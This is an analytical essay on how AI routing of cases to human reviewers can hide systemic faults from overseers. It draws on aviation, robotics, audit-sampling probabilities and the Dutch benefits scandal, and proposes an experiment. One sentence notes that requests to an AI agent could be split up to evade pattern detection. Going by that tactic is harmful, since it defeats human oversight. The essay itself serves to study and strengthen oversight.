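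The forgotten turn matters most for the argument about overview. The controller was guiding a line of aircraft round a rectangular path towards the runway, and turned the aircraft behind the crew but not the crew's own. No single message was wrong, so only someone following the whole sequence could notice the fault. Five of the six crews count as "aware" because they showed some awareness of being in a line of arrivals, but none detected the missed turn. Hearing all the messages was not enough for these crews to find the fault, at least on one attempt each. This is a reason to be a little less confident that the clerks would find the surcharge simply because they handle windscreen claims.

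The simulation also gives limited evidence of how crews are affected when they lose the party line, because the researchers compared voice radio with datalink in only one event, the blocked runway. In six runs of each kind, aircraft with voice radio took an average of 6.0 seconds to reach their lowest point after the instruction to abandon the landing, while aircraft with datalink took 8.3 seconds and lost about 20 feet more. Crews with voice radio had overheard the trouble on the runway and could prepare, but they also didn't have to read a message, and the controller's tone may have conveyed urgency. Midkiff and Hansman could not separate these explanations.

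### Sharing information on purpose

If datalink removes incidental information, designers can try to restore it. *The Effect of Shared Information on Pilot/Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation* (Farley, Hansman and colleagues, 1998) describes a digital party line that would show pilots and controllers the same traffic and weather. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information* (Farley, 1999) gives the final results of the experiment. Six pairs, each made up of a working pilot and a working controller, handled storms and heavy traffic in 36 simulated runs of about ten minutes. In half the runs, only the pilot could see the weather and only the controller could see the traffic. In the other half, both people could see the weather and the traffic. Each run included a weather hazard and a traffic conflict that called for action from anyone aware of them.

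With the shared display, controllers showed awareness of 94 per cent of the weather hazards, against 50 per cent without it. Pilots showed awareness of 56 per cent of the traffic conflicts with the display and none without it, although the zero is partly an artefact, since controllers often dealt with a conflict before the pilot could show awareness of it. Aircraft came too close to each other five times, always in runs without shared information. Farley attributes three of these incidents to high workload and distraction, including a wrong turn by the researcher flying the background traffic. The other two were serious, and poor awareness seems to explain them. In one, two aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other at the same altitude while flying through the same gap in a storm front. But both serious incidents would fall in the runs without sharing about one time in four by chance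 alone.

A smaller exercise in the same experiment bears more directly on how people form an overview. After each run without a weather display, controllers drew the storms on a map, inferring their positions from pilots' requests and the paths aircraft had taken. Storms obstructed 135 stretches of airway across all the runs, and controllers marked only 62 of them. They also marked 46 of the 333 clear stretches as obstructed. Their drawings followed the paths of aircraft that had negotiated a detour. In several cases, a controller drew a storm over an area that other aircraft had just flown through, and the worst of these errors involved aircraft that kept to their course and hardly spoke to the controller. Farley suggests that, when controllers are busy, the unusual aircraft may stand out more in their minds.

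This supports but also complicates the claim that people form their overview from what reaches them (premise 3). Controllers built their picture of the whole sector from the exceptions, even though the routine aircraft were on the screen throughout. A clerk who receives only exceptions cannot do better, but sending her the routine claims again might not help much if she remembers the strange ones and forgets the rest. The controllers made the drawings from memory after the run, without their usual weather aids, so working controllers would presumably do better.

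A good display also beat inference from individual aircraft by a wide margin, which favours the manager with the dashboard. The designers had an advantage, though, because everyone in aviation already knew that storms matter, whereas nobody at the insurer had thought of charting surcharges. (Whether machine-made summaries can get round this is a question for a later section.)

### Where pilots differ from overseers

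Datalink follows a fixed rule that sends each message to the aircraft it concerns, so a pilot knows she isn't hearing what the controller says to everyone else. The rule also doesn't select messages by how confident a machine is about them. A clerk whose claims come from a learned router doesn't know what she isn't seeing, and the router does select by confidence. The party-line studies are therefore good evidence that people use incidental information, but no evidence about how a model's selection distorts their picture. Experiments in which a machine set people's tasks or directed their attention are more relevant to that question.

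Pilots also don't supervise the controller. Midkiff and Hansman found that crews often assumed the controller had the full picture and were reluctant to suggest a mistake. In the survey, pilots rated overhearing controllers' errors at 3.9 for importance but only 3.1 for reliability. Hansman and colleagues point out that crews acted most on items that came up when they weren't busy and that they could act on without involving the controller. An overseer's job is to question the system, so the low rate of action in the simulator probably understates what overseers would do with the same information. Crews might have caught the missed turn if somebody had asked them to check the controller's work. Farley and colleagues report that some controllers in the later experiment worried that pilots who could see the traffic would become "less complacent" about instructions, which would be welcome in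 an overseer.

Clerks also have more time than a crew. A crew has seconds to make sense of an aircraft crossing the runway, while the surcharge could go on for months and clerks can complain to each other about it. This should make a fault that spans several claims easier to notice than one that spans several radio messages, although clerks also have more time to forget the earlier claims.

### How much an overseer needs to know

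Senaratne and colleagues criticise research on human-robot teams for assuming that more awareness is always better. They interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working alongside robots, in settings that included simulated disaster sites, orchards, mines and aircraft manufacturing. All 16 agreed that the awareness they needed varied over time. In the resulting framework, required awareness is a range that shifts during a mission. A person who falls below the range may intervene late or not at all, while "excess" awareness may do no immediate harm but can tire them out or leave them unable to take on other tasks. Some participants said that a person watching many robots needs a high-level picture, because detailed knowledge of each robot isn't feasible.

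This is a good answer to anyone who wants overseers to read every case, but a weaker one to the argument about overview, because overview requires only enough knowledge to notice certain patterns. Ten reviewers who each read a random tenth of the claims may each learn enough to notice common faults, even though none of them sees more than 100 claims.

The interviews also contain a hint of support for the argument. Participants generally needed less awareness when robots were more autonomous. But two of them had used a simulated search-and-rescue system in which the robot could itself decide when to switch between driving autonomously and handing control to the operator. With that system, greater autonomy sometimes required more awareness, because the operator also had to notice each switch and judge whether it was appropriate. One of the two described having to "fight for control". This is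 close to AI-led allocation, since the robot was deciding who drove, but the evidence comes from only two people talking about one system.

"Required" awareness is also easier to specify for a robot than for an insurer. Senaratne and colleagues define it by what the task needs at the time, and a designer of rescue robots can list most of that in advance: where the robot is, whether it has lost its connection, whether it is about to fall down a hole. Nobody could have listed the surcharge, because the insurer didn't know it existed, so an interface that showed only what overseers were known to need would have left it out.

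Five participants said they needed less awareness as a mission went on, and some explained that they had learned what to expect by then. A clerk who has handled every kind of claim for ten years could probably oversee the model from a small sample of claims for quite a while. Clerks who joined after the model arrived lack that experience, and even the experienced clerk's knowledge will go out of date as garages change their invoices and engineers retrain the model.

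## How accurate routing can hide a systemic fault

A systemic fault repeats across cases or lies in the relation between them. The chance of noticing one from a small sample of cases depends on how common the fault is and which instances of it reach people. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of that chance, but the estimate varies greatly depending on what "accurate routing" means.

### Two meanings of accurate routing

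The weaker claim is that routing can be accurate on average while its remaining mistakes share a cause. The garage invoices are an example.

A well-calibrated model can still have such a fault. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, where the model's confidence has to match how often it is right within each group. Researchers usually group cases by confidence level. If a model gives 50,000 claims a confidence of 99 per cent and gets 500 of them wrong, it passes this test perfectly, whether the 500 are scattered or all come from one chain. If they all come from one chain, the model would fail badly when the claims are grouped by garage, but someone has to think of grouping them that way.

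With this kind of fault, each routing decision is right only given the distinctions the router can make. A router that recognised the chain's invoices would send them to a clerk. Improving the router would therefore help, but someone would first have to find out what needed improving.

Even if every case goes to the right place and receives the right decision, the system can still fail by missing a pattern across the cases. Suppose 50 customers claim for water damage over a winter. All are honest, and the model pays each of them the correct amount, as a clerk would have. But all 50 floods came from the same make of washing-machine hose, and the insurer never warns its other customers or asks the manufacturer for its money back.

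In the more familiar case of fraud, one person might file 50 small insurance claims under different names, each with a plausible receipt. Paying them is "correct" in a slightly looser sense, because the insurer wouldn't pay if it knew about the fraud, but it is the right decision on the evidence in each file. Someone could split up requests to an AI agent in the same way.

Better case-by-case routing can't fix this, because the deferral rule compares the person with the model one case at a time, and the two would do equally well on each of these cases. The argument therefore holds "even when each routing decision is right" only if the cases are linked.

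### An invented example

In this invented example, an organisation has 100,000 cases. A model handles 95,000 itself and sends 5,000 to 20 reviewers, who review 250 each. A fault with a single cause affects 500 cases, but the model is confident about nearly all of them, so it sends only 5 of them to reviewers.

Suppose a reviewer gets suspicious on meeting the same oddity twice. If the 5 cases fall at random among the reviewers, the probability that they all go to different people is

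$$\frac{20}{20}\cdot\frac{19}{20}\cdot\frac{18}{20}\cdot\frac{17}{20}\cdot\frac{16}{20}\approx 0.58$$

which leaves a chance of about 42 per cent that anyone sees two. If the same reviewers had received 5,000 cases drawn at random, about 25 faulty ones would have reached them, and it is almost certain that someone would have seen two. The amount of human reading is the same in both arrangements, so the whole difference comes from the model's selection.

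Even if the fault makes every affected decision wrong, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, say from 97 to 96.5 per cent. A manager could easily mistake that for a bad month, if she can measure accuracy at all.

The 42 per cent figure is too low if reviewers compare notes, or if an experienced reviewer needs only one case. It is too high if reviewers often miss the fault. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance that any one of them spots it twice drops to about 12 per cent. The fault may also be hard to notice in these 5 cases, because the router presumably sent them to people for some other reason, and reviewers will be looking at that instead.

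### Reading cases at random

The main reply to the argument is that the organisation can add an audit sample. If someone draws 600 of the 100,000 cases at random, the chance that at least one is faulty is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{600}\approx 0.95$$

and the chance of at least two is about 80 per cent. One person reading 600 random cases is thus much more likely to meet the fault twice than any of 20 people reading 5,000 cases that the model picked. But one person does have to read them all. If the 20 reviewers take 30 each, the chance that any of them sees two falls to about 18 per cent.

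The sample adds work but does not reduce accuracy, provided that the machine's answer stands in the meantime. At ten minutes a case, 600 cases take 100 hours.

An organisation with no spare staff time would have to return 600 of the routed cases to the machine. If people are 15 percentage points more accurate than the machine on those cases, this would lead to about 90 more wrong decisions, or fewer if the organisation returns cases on which people and the machine are almost equally accurate. The extra errors seem worth accepting for an 80 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 500 cases in every batch, although nobody knows in advance whether there is such a fault.

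The reader may not recognise every faulty case she sees. If she recognises half of them, her chance of spotting two is 44 per cent, and she needs a second batch of the same size to bring it back to 80 per cent. She may also tend to agree with the machine's decision, so it would probably be better to hide that decision until she has reached her own.

Audit samples are much worse at catching linked cases. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 cases are linked. A sample of 600 contains two or more of them only about 4 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance that at least one reader sees two or more of the relevant cases.

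| Cases drawn at random | 500 cases with a shared fault | 50 linked cases |
|---|---|---|
| 600, split among 20 people | 18% | under 1% |
| 600, read by one person | 80% | 4% |
| 5,000, split among 20 people | over 99% | 13% |
| 6,000, read by one person | over 99% | about 80% |

A pair of cases helps only if both are in the sample. Someone who reads a fraction $f$ of all cases sees any given case with probability $f$, but any given pair with probability of roughly $f^2$. For a sample of 600 in 100,000, that is about 1 in 28,000 for each pair. Raising the chance of seeing at least one pair to 80 per cent would take a sample of about 6,000, which is more cases than people handle now in total. The reader would then have to realise that two ordinary claims for water damage, perhaps 3,000 files apart, were related.

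Drawing whole groups of cases doesn't rescue the idea. If the organisation could sort its cases into 2,000 groups of 50, and the linked cases happened to form one of them, a reader who took 12 whole groups would see all 50 linked cases or none. The chance of drawing the right group is 0.6 per cent. (Software that compares every case with every other doesn't have this problem, and a later section considers how well it does.)

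But it is unclear how much of this loss comes from AI-led allocation. If people decided all 100,000 cases at 250 each, the organisation would need 400 people, and there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them got two of the 50 linked cases. With 20 people reading random cases, the chance falls to 13 per cent, and with a router that sends them none of the linked cases, it is zero. Most of the drop therefore comes from having fewer people, and only the last 13 points come from letting a model choose what they read. For the shared fault, most of the drop comes from the model's selection, since 20 people reading random cases would almost certainly meet the fault twice. So the model's selection does the most damage with faults that a random audit sample would catch, while a small staff would miss most linked faults however its cases were chosen.

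### Unknown unknowns

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls a model's confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces such mistakes to mismatches between the training data and the cases a model later processes, which is why they tend to share a cause. If almost no invoices in the training data had a surcharge on the second page, nothing in that data would make the model less confident when one does.

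*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) shows that random checking can work very badly when the important mistakes are rare. In its example, a firm wants to keep adverts off web pages that contain hate speech, which are fewer than 1 in 1,000. Even if the firm's classifier gets 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages right, a person reading at random would go through about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. The usual way to save effort is to read the pages about which the classifier is least certain, but Attenberg and colleagues object that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look".

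They instead paid online workers to hunt for pages the classifier would get wrong. Workers saw the classifier's verdict straight away and earned up to 50 cents per mistake, with the highest payments for mistakes the classifier made with full confidence. For comparison, other people checked a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For hate speech, the classifier got 27 per cent of the workers' submissions wrong, compared with 9 per cent of the sample. For adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 per cent. A quarter of the mistakes workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100 per cent confidence.

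A new model trained on these mistakes could tell the harmful pages from the harmless ones fairly well, so the mistakes must also have had something in common. The result may overstate how much confident mistakes cluster in general, because a worker who has found one weak spot has good reason to submit more pages like it.

This partly supports the argument about overview and partly weakens it. It confirms that confident mistakes come in patterns and that checking the uncertain cases misses them. But the workers found the patterns without special training or any particular knowledge of the whole flow of pages, because they were told to look and paid for it. A clerk allowed to search all the claims for the model's mistakes might do better than one who reads a representative sample. However, the workers could pick any page on the web, while a clerk who sees only routed claims can't search the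 rest. The workers also needed guidance. In an early version of the game, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since these were easier to find than the hateful pages it had missed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automate part of the search for mistakes. Their method groups cases by similarity and confidence, has a person give the right answer for a few, and then concentrates on groups where mistakes turn up while still trying others. A person should need to read fewer cases than with a purely random sample, as long as the faulty cases resemble one another in ways the software can detect.

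How long a confident mistake lasts depends partly on whether anyone outside complains. Attenberg and colleagues point out that cardholders report fraudulent charges, but a firm may never learn that it passed a hateful page as harmless. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) studies models that predict which students will struggle on online courses. If the model is confidently wrong about a student who needs help, the teacher may not step in, and the student may drop out without telling anyone why. Small underpayments probably often go unreported too.

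More capable models don't necessarily know when they are wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the results of scientific experiments. The models were often highly confident in wrong predictions, and their stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Human ratings of each result's predictability tracked the models' accuracy better. Predicting experiments is harder than deciding claims, and a router can use better measures than a model's stated confidence. But a router that relied on it would not even be accurate on average.

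### When allocation produces its own evidence

The cases that people review often become training data, so a router can influence the evidence its designers later use to judge it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this effect in software that sends police to wherever past records predict crime.

In the model, an urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, go to the area that matches its colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls are the software's record of crime, and the share of red balls is the chance that the police go to A.

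Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The long-run split of recorded crime is still a random draw from a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so it may be far from half and half. If the urn started with one of each, every split is equally likely. The police could end up spending 90 per cent of their time in A, and the record would seem to justify this by showing nine times as many crimes there as in B.

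When crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. If a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B, then in the long run the police go only to B. This is because the police find crimes only where they go. Write $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ for the crime rates and $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of balls. The chance that the next new ball is for A is

$$\frac{\lambda_A n_A}{\lambda_A n_A+\lambda_B n_B}$$

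when it should be $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. An area that is slightly ahead gets more visits, which put it further ahead.

Reports from residents help, because they don't depend on where the police are. Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, where estimated rates of drug use would justify sending 56.7 per cent of police to the busier of two areas. When their simulation used only the crimes that police discovered, it sent all of them there. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, their formula gives about 60 per cent, which is slightly too high. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues call a strong assumption.

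Ensign and colleagues also offer a correction. If police go to A 90 per cent of the time, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they find there, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. This worked in their simulations, though it too relies on police and residents recording crime at its true rate. The correction also needs every area to get some visits. Similarly, if a router never sends its confident cases to anyone, there are no reviews of those cases to use in a correction. An audit sample helps here too, because it gives every case a known chance of review.

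The urn fits fraud checks better than deferral. When a model sends people suspicious-looking cases, each fraud they confirm makes similar cases look more suspicious. Under deferral, the model sends people the cases it is unsure about. Their answers should make it surer about such cases, and their attention should then move elsewhere. A runaway loop therefore seems less likely at the insurer. But the model would still get no corrections on the claims it handles itself, and if engineers retrained it on its own past decisions, the underpaid invoices would enter the training data as correct.

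### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, public agencies have used models to choose files for human review. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam used a system that ranked every benefit recipient in the city between 2017 and 2021, and officials referred the top 10 per cent for investigation. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) found that a Dutch system for checking student grants was more likely to select students from racialised groups and those in vocational education. In the best-documented case, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

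From 2013, the tax authorities gave each application a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that engineers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. The model added up points for several dozen risk factors, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to civil servants, who were not told why the score was high. This is AI-led allocation, and a loop like the urn's could have formed, because an application that nobody checks can't add to the record of incorrect ones. Amnesty International doesn't measure whether that happened.

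A civil servant reviewing a flagged file could check the signature and the payments, but she could not tell from that file that the model was flagging foreign parents far more often than Dutch ones. She would also have needed to know who was in the files the model had approved. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the disparity only after several dozen people had complained to it in early 2021. It requested data on everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, and the first set took about five months to arrive.

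In the results published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the model would select a parent of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for a parent of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times in 2018. These figures are not adjusted for other factors. The model also gave high scores to people on low incomes, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, so the citizenship factor may explain only part of the gap.

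Reviewers could not have seen the fault in any single file, and it persisted for years while they reviewed the files that a model had picked for them. But the routing was not accurate, since the unequal selection was itself the fault. The example therefore supports the premise that some serious faults are visible only across cases, but it does not show that accurate routing would hide them.

Most of the harm to families came from what happened after selection. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blames a rigid law with no hardship clause, an "all or nothing" approach to repayment, and courts that upheld it until October 2019. A missing signature could be enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received. If the model had picked families at random, these rules would have ruined different families.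 Only the unequal selection and the suspension of payments that immediately followed it can fairly be attributed to the model. The inquiry did not determine what share of the harm these caused, because risk profiles were outside its remit.

The discrimination did not depend on the model either. A separate anti-fraud programme called CAF had an odds ratio of 16.10 in 2014, almost twice the model's. Civil servants also searched their databases by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

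The inquiry's account of the warnings fits the argument about overview better, but only in part. When the National Ombudsman reported on the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, those responsible took it for an isolated case that they had already resolved, as people without an overview might. But officials at the social affairs ministry had warned as early as August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, and the inquiry lists fear of the financial and legal consequences, and of bad publicity, among the explanations for the delay. Leaders had been told about the problem and found it awkward, so the delay could have happened without a router hiding the problem from them.

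A random sample of files might also not have helped the reviewers. Some civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". A reviewer who already believed that foreign parents were more likely to cheat would have been unlikely to report their over-selection as a fault.

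## Experiments in which a machine set people's tasks or attention

The estimates of how often reviewers would meet a hidden fault were based on the assumption that reviewers know little about the cases a machine keeps. This is plausible, but experiments with people can test it. The closest experiments come from robotics, where researchers have let a machine assign people's work or direct their attention, and compared the results with those of people who made these choices themselves. Few of these researchers measured what the people knew.

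### A robot that schedules the team

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 24 people each assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The model came in eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch, inspect and build each kit, finishing within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The robot could only fetch, and team members had to take turns at the fetching stations, so a poor division of the work left people waiting.

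Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order: allocating all the tasks, choosing only their own tasks and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot allocate everything. The robot used a scheduling algorithm, which also ordered the tasks under all three arrangements.

| Who allocated the tasks | Time to allocate and schedule | Time to assemble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
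| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| The participant for herself, the robot for the others | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The robot saved almost six minutes out of fifteen, nearly five of them because its algorithm decided faster than people did on a problem with many constraints. Assembly was only about 11 per cent faster. Poor metaknowledge explained people's bad delegation in the image-classification experiments, but it can't explain much here, because participants had a list of how long each team member would take over each task.

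Participants in Gombolay and colleagues' experiment were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the tasks, and least willing when they had to allocate them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. One participant found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some suggested letting the robot assign tasks while people kept the right to override it. Factory workers might feel differently, since the participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with a robot that did not threaten their jobs. But if machine allocation does reduce overview, the people affected may not object, at least at first.

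In a 2015 extension with the same title, Gombolay and colleagues added teams in which a person took over the robot's role. Participants generally valued human teammates more, but giving a teammate authority over the schedule improved their opinion of a robot more than of a person. Participants were also more likely to assign themselves a disproportionate share of the work when the team included a robot. Someone who allocates tasks may therefore know more about the work partly because she keeps more of it.

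### What people knew about their team

Unlike these two papers, *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) measured awareness. It used the same kind of robot, Lego task and division of authority. Each of the 20 participants experienced only one of the three arrangements. They all had three minutes to study the finished schedule and did not know that a test was coming.

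About 200 seconds into the work, the researchers stopped it and asked the participant what each team member was doing, what each had last finished, everything each had done so far, and what each would do next. The score was the number of tasks the participant wrongly named or left out across all three team members, so a higher score means poorer awareness.

| Average number of mistakes about | Participant allocated | Shared | Robot allocated |
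|---|---|---|---|
| What each team member was doing | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| Everything each had done so far | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

On both questions, people made more than twice as many mistakes when the robot allocated everything as when they allocated everything themselves. Nearly eight mistakes is a lot for a team of three working for just over three minutes. However, only two of the differences in the table are statistically significant. They are the gap between the robot's allocation and shared allocation for current actions, and the gap between the robot's allocation and the participant's for past actions. The second only just met the corrected threshold (p < 0.0158, against 0.0167).

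Gombolay and colleagues conclude that awareness decreased as the robot gained autonomy. The figures support only the narrower claim that people knew least when the robot allocated everything. People who shared the decision knew as much as anyone about the present but seem to have known rather little about the past. This could be due to chance, since each group had only about seven people, but the 2014 experiment suggests another possible reason. When participants chose only their own tasks, they tended to pick work that depended less on their teammates than when they allocated for the whole team, and so may have had less need to keep track of the others.

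People who allocated every task may have had an unfair advantage. If they gave themselves more of the tasks, as participants with a robot did in the earlier research, they had fewer of other people's tasks to remember. The reported scores also omit the question closest to an overseer's job, which asked who would finish the remaining work if the robot dropped out. They cover only the other four factual questions.

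Participants who allocated everything were more confident that they knew what their teammates were doing than those in the other two groups. So those who worked to the robot's schedule knew less and felt less sure, which is better than knowing less without realising it. In Hemmer's experiment, by contrast, people who labelled only the images an AI sent them were more confident than people who labelled random ones. The Lego teams worked in one room, so a participant could see her teammates doing things she hadn't followed. Hemmer's participants saw few or none of the images the AI kept, and the same would be true of the insurer's clerks.

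### Losing track of work in plain sight

The participants who followed the robot's schedule had read all of it and could watch the team carry it out. Premise 2 of the argument, that people receive only a selected part of the whole, therefore can't explain why they knew less. The main difference was that they had not worked out the allocation themselves.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists, and then had it fail. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of this loss is a shift from active to passive processing. People who are only watching can skip working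 out what the information means, which they would have to do to make the decision themselves.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber studied various ways of dividing control of a changing task between a person and a computer. According to the summary by Gombolay and colleagues, more automation improved performance while the automation worked, but people performed much worse if it failed.

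This bears on an earlier option that seemed to take little effort, in which a clerk reads a windscreen claim while the model's decision stands. If passive processing is the problem, she might read 50 claims and take in very little. She would probably learn more by deciding each claim herself before seeing the model's decision, even if hers had no effect on the customer.

Research on AI advice gives another reason to hide the model's decision. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), Fügener and colleagues found that advice from an AI made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each of them. Reviewers who pool what they notice have less to pool if they have all adopted the machine's view. This finding is about advice, though, and allocation may not have the same effect, because two clerks who receive different claims may still know different things.

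### Choosing where an operator looks

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested a situation quite close to that of the insurer's clerks, who don't choose which claim to look at next. One person supervised up to eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect 22 tokens from a maze-like building. The operator dealt with one robot at a time, giving it a destination, changing its route or helping it pick up a token. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

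In a preliminary study with 16 people, many operators with eight robots sent too many inside and couldn't get them all out in time. Crandall and colleagues used these data to simulate the whole system and compute which robots an operator should attend to first in each minute. The simulation predicted that following these priorities would raise the score by nearly three points.

Twelve new people then tried three versions of the controls. In one they chose robots freely, in another they chose with the recommended robots highlighted, and in the third they pressed a "Next" button and dealt with whichever robot the software picked. Scores did not show the predicted gain. They were slightly lower when the software picked, although the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.609).

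Part of the reason was that operators spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the software had picked it than when they had picked it themselves. Crandall and colleagues think operators needed the extra time to find out what was happening with a robot they hadn't chosen. That explanation fits the argument about overview fairly well, but the researchers inferred it from the timings and did not test what operators knew. Once the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, it predicted the scores correctly.

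The deferral rule has the same weakness, since it also takes people's performance as fixed. Here, people's speed depended on who did the choosing, so priorities that were best according to the old data were no better than people's own once the software enforced them. (A more sensitive mouse wheel also upset the original prediction, by cutting the time people needed for one of their tasks from 20 seconds to 15.)

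Eight of the twelve operators liked the highlighting best, and eight liked the automatic choice least, even though they found it less mentally demanding. The Lego builders had roughly the opposite preferences, possibly because the robot's schedule clearly saved them time, while most operators didn't think the recommendations were particularly good. Still, several operators said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed. So a machine that suggests where to look can help people notice more, provided they are still free to look elsewhere.

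### A short task without a measurable loss

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Planning for Peer-to-peer Teaming and its Evaluation in Remote Human-Robot Interaction* (Narayanan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Nineteen volunteers each spent 20 minutes working with a simulated robot that was counting casualties in a damaged office building. They saw the building only through the robot's camera, and also had to solve puzzles that represented the other demands on a rescuer's attention. Some volunteers had a robot that could plan its own way through the rooms, while the rest had one that listed the available actions and waited for an instruction.

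Volunteers with the planning robot covered more rooms and did better on the puzzles. A questionnaire showed no significant difference in situation awareness, although *Plan or not* (2014), a longer account of the experiment, includes the hypothesis that a planning robot would reduce it.

But with nine or ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. It also relied on people's ratings of their own awareness, which are less reliable than a test. In the Lego experiment, people who shared the allocation were less sure what their teammates were doing than people who allocated everything, but they made no more mistakes about it.

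The volunteers also gave up less control than the builders who let the robot allocate everything. After each action, the robot highlighted its next planned action and gave the volunteer ten seconds to pick something else. At first, most volunteers relied on their own choices. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the highlighting kept people informed. That seems right to me as a matter of design, but nobody tested it by removing the highlighting.

 

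Spending ten seconds on each of the 850 claims the model decides would take the insurer less than two and a half hours a week. That is manageable, but ten seconds is hardly enough time to look past the first page of an invoice.

### Who adjusts the automation

The division of work between people and machines can also change as a job goes on. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared automation that adjusts itself, automation that the operator adjusts, and a mixture of the two. Participants supervised 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people in the wilderness. The searchers also picked up objects, some from the missing people's backpacks and many irrelevant, and queued them for the participant to sort.

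When the searchers directed themselves, the participant only sorted the queue, a position very similar to the clerks'. When the operator was in charge, she chose the search areas and decided how independently the searchers worked. In the mixed condition, the searchers chose their own areas unless she overruled them.

In an experiment with 18 participants, the self-directed searchers covered almost 90 per cent of the map, compared with 63 per cent under mixed control and less than 55 per cent under the operator's control. The self-directed searchers found the most objects but the fewest missing people, because participants in the other two arrangements concentrated the search on likely areas. An earlier experiment with 12 participants had found no significant difference between the arrangements in the number of missing people found. After that experiment, Hardin and Goodrich made the searchers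 slower and less observant, which they acknowledge was less realistic and made human input matter more.

These experiments measured performance rather than awareness, but one result shows that people can also lose track of work they allocate themselves, so human allocation shouldn't be treated as the ideal. When operators directed 200 searchers, the searchers stood idle 18 per cent of the time, partly because the operators hadn't noticed that searchers had finished.

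In a 2004 study summarised by Gombolay and colleagues, Kaber and Endsley measured people's awareness while the level of automation changed. People were more aware at lower levels of automation. They didn't feel they had less to do during periods of high automation, because they were still monitoring the machine. These findings concern how much the machine does, not who should decide when that changes. Neither study shows whether people know less when the automation adjusts itself than when they adjust it.

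### A direct test

All these experiments were short, and most involved only a handful of robots or teammates. Where researchers measured awareness, they asked about a team's current state or its last few minutes. No researchers planted a fault that ran through many cases to see who would notice it. If the Lego test used claims instead of kits, a clerk could answer every question correctly and still miss the garage chain's surcharge.

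A better test would separate the effect of which cases people read from the effect of choosing them. Suppose researchers write 10,000 realistic insurance claims and recruit experienced claims staff, who each read 300 of them over four weeks, or 15 per working day. A model decides the rest. The staff fall into four groups:

| Group | Which 300 claims each person reads |
|---|---|
| Model's choice | Those on which the model expects a person to add most accuracy |
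| Random | A random draw |
| Own choice | Those she picks from a list with one line per claim |
| Partner's choice | Exactly those that someone in the own-choice group picked |

Comparing the group given the model's choice with the group given a random draw would show how the model's selection affects people's knowledge. Comparing people who picked their own claims with partners who read the same ones would show whether choosing itself matters, as the Lego experiment suggests it does. A fifth group could receive the model's choice, a plain explanation of how the model selects, and a weekly summary of everything it left out. If people can correct for a selection once they understand it, this group should do about as well as the random one.

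If the model kept nearly all the claims affected by the planted fault, the random group would find the fault more often simply because it received more examples. That result is predictable without an experiment, so the researchers should run a second version in which every person receives the same number of faulty claims, say six. Any remaining difference would come from what people know about ordinary claims and whether that knowledge helps them notice an odd one.

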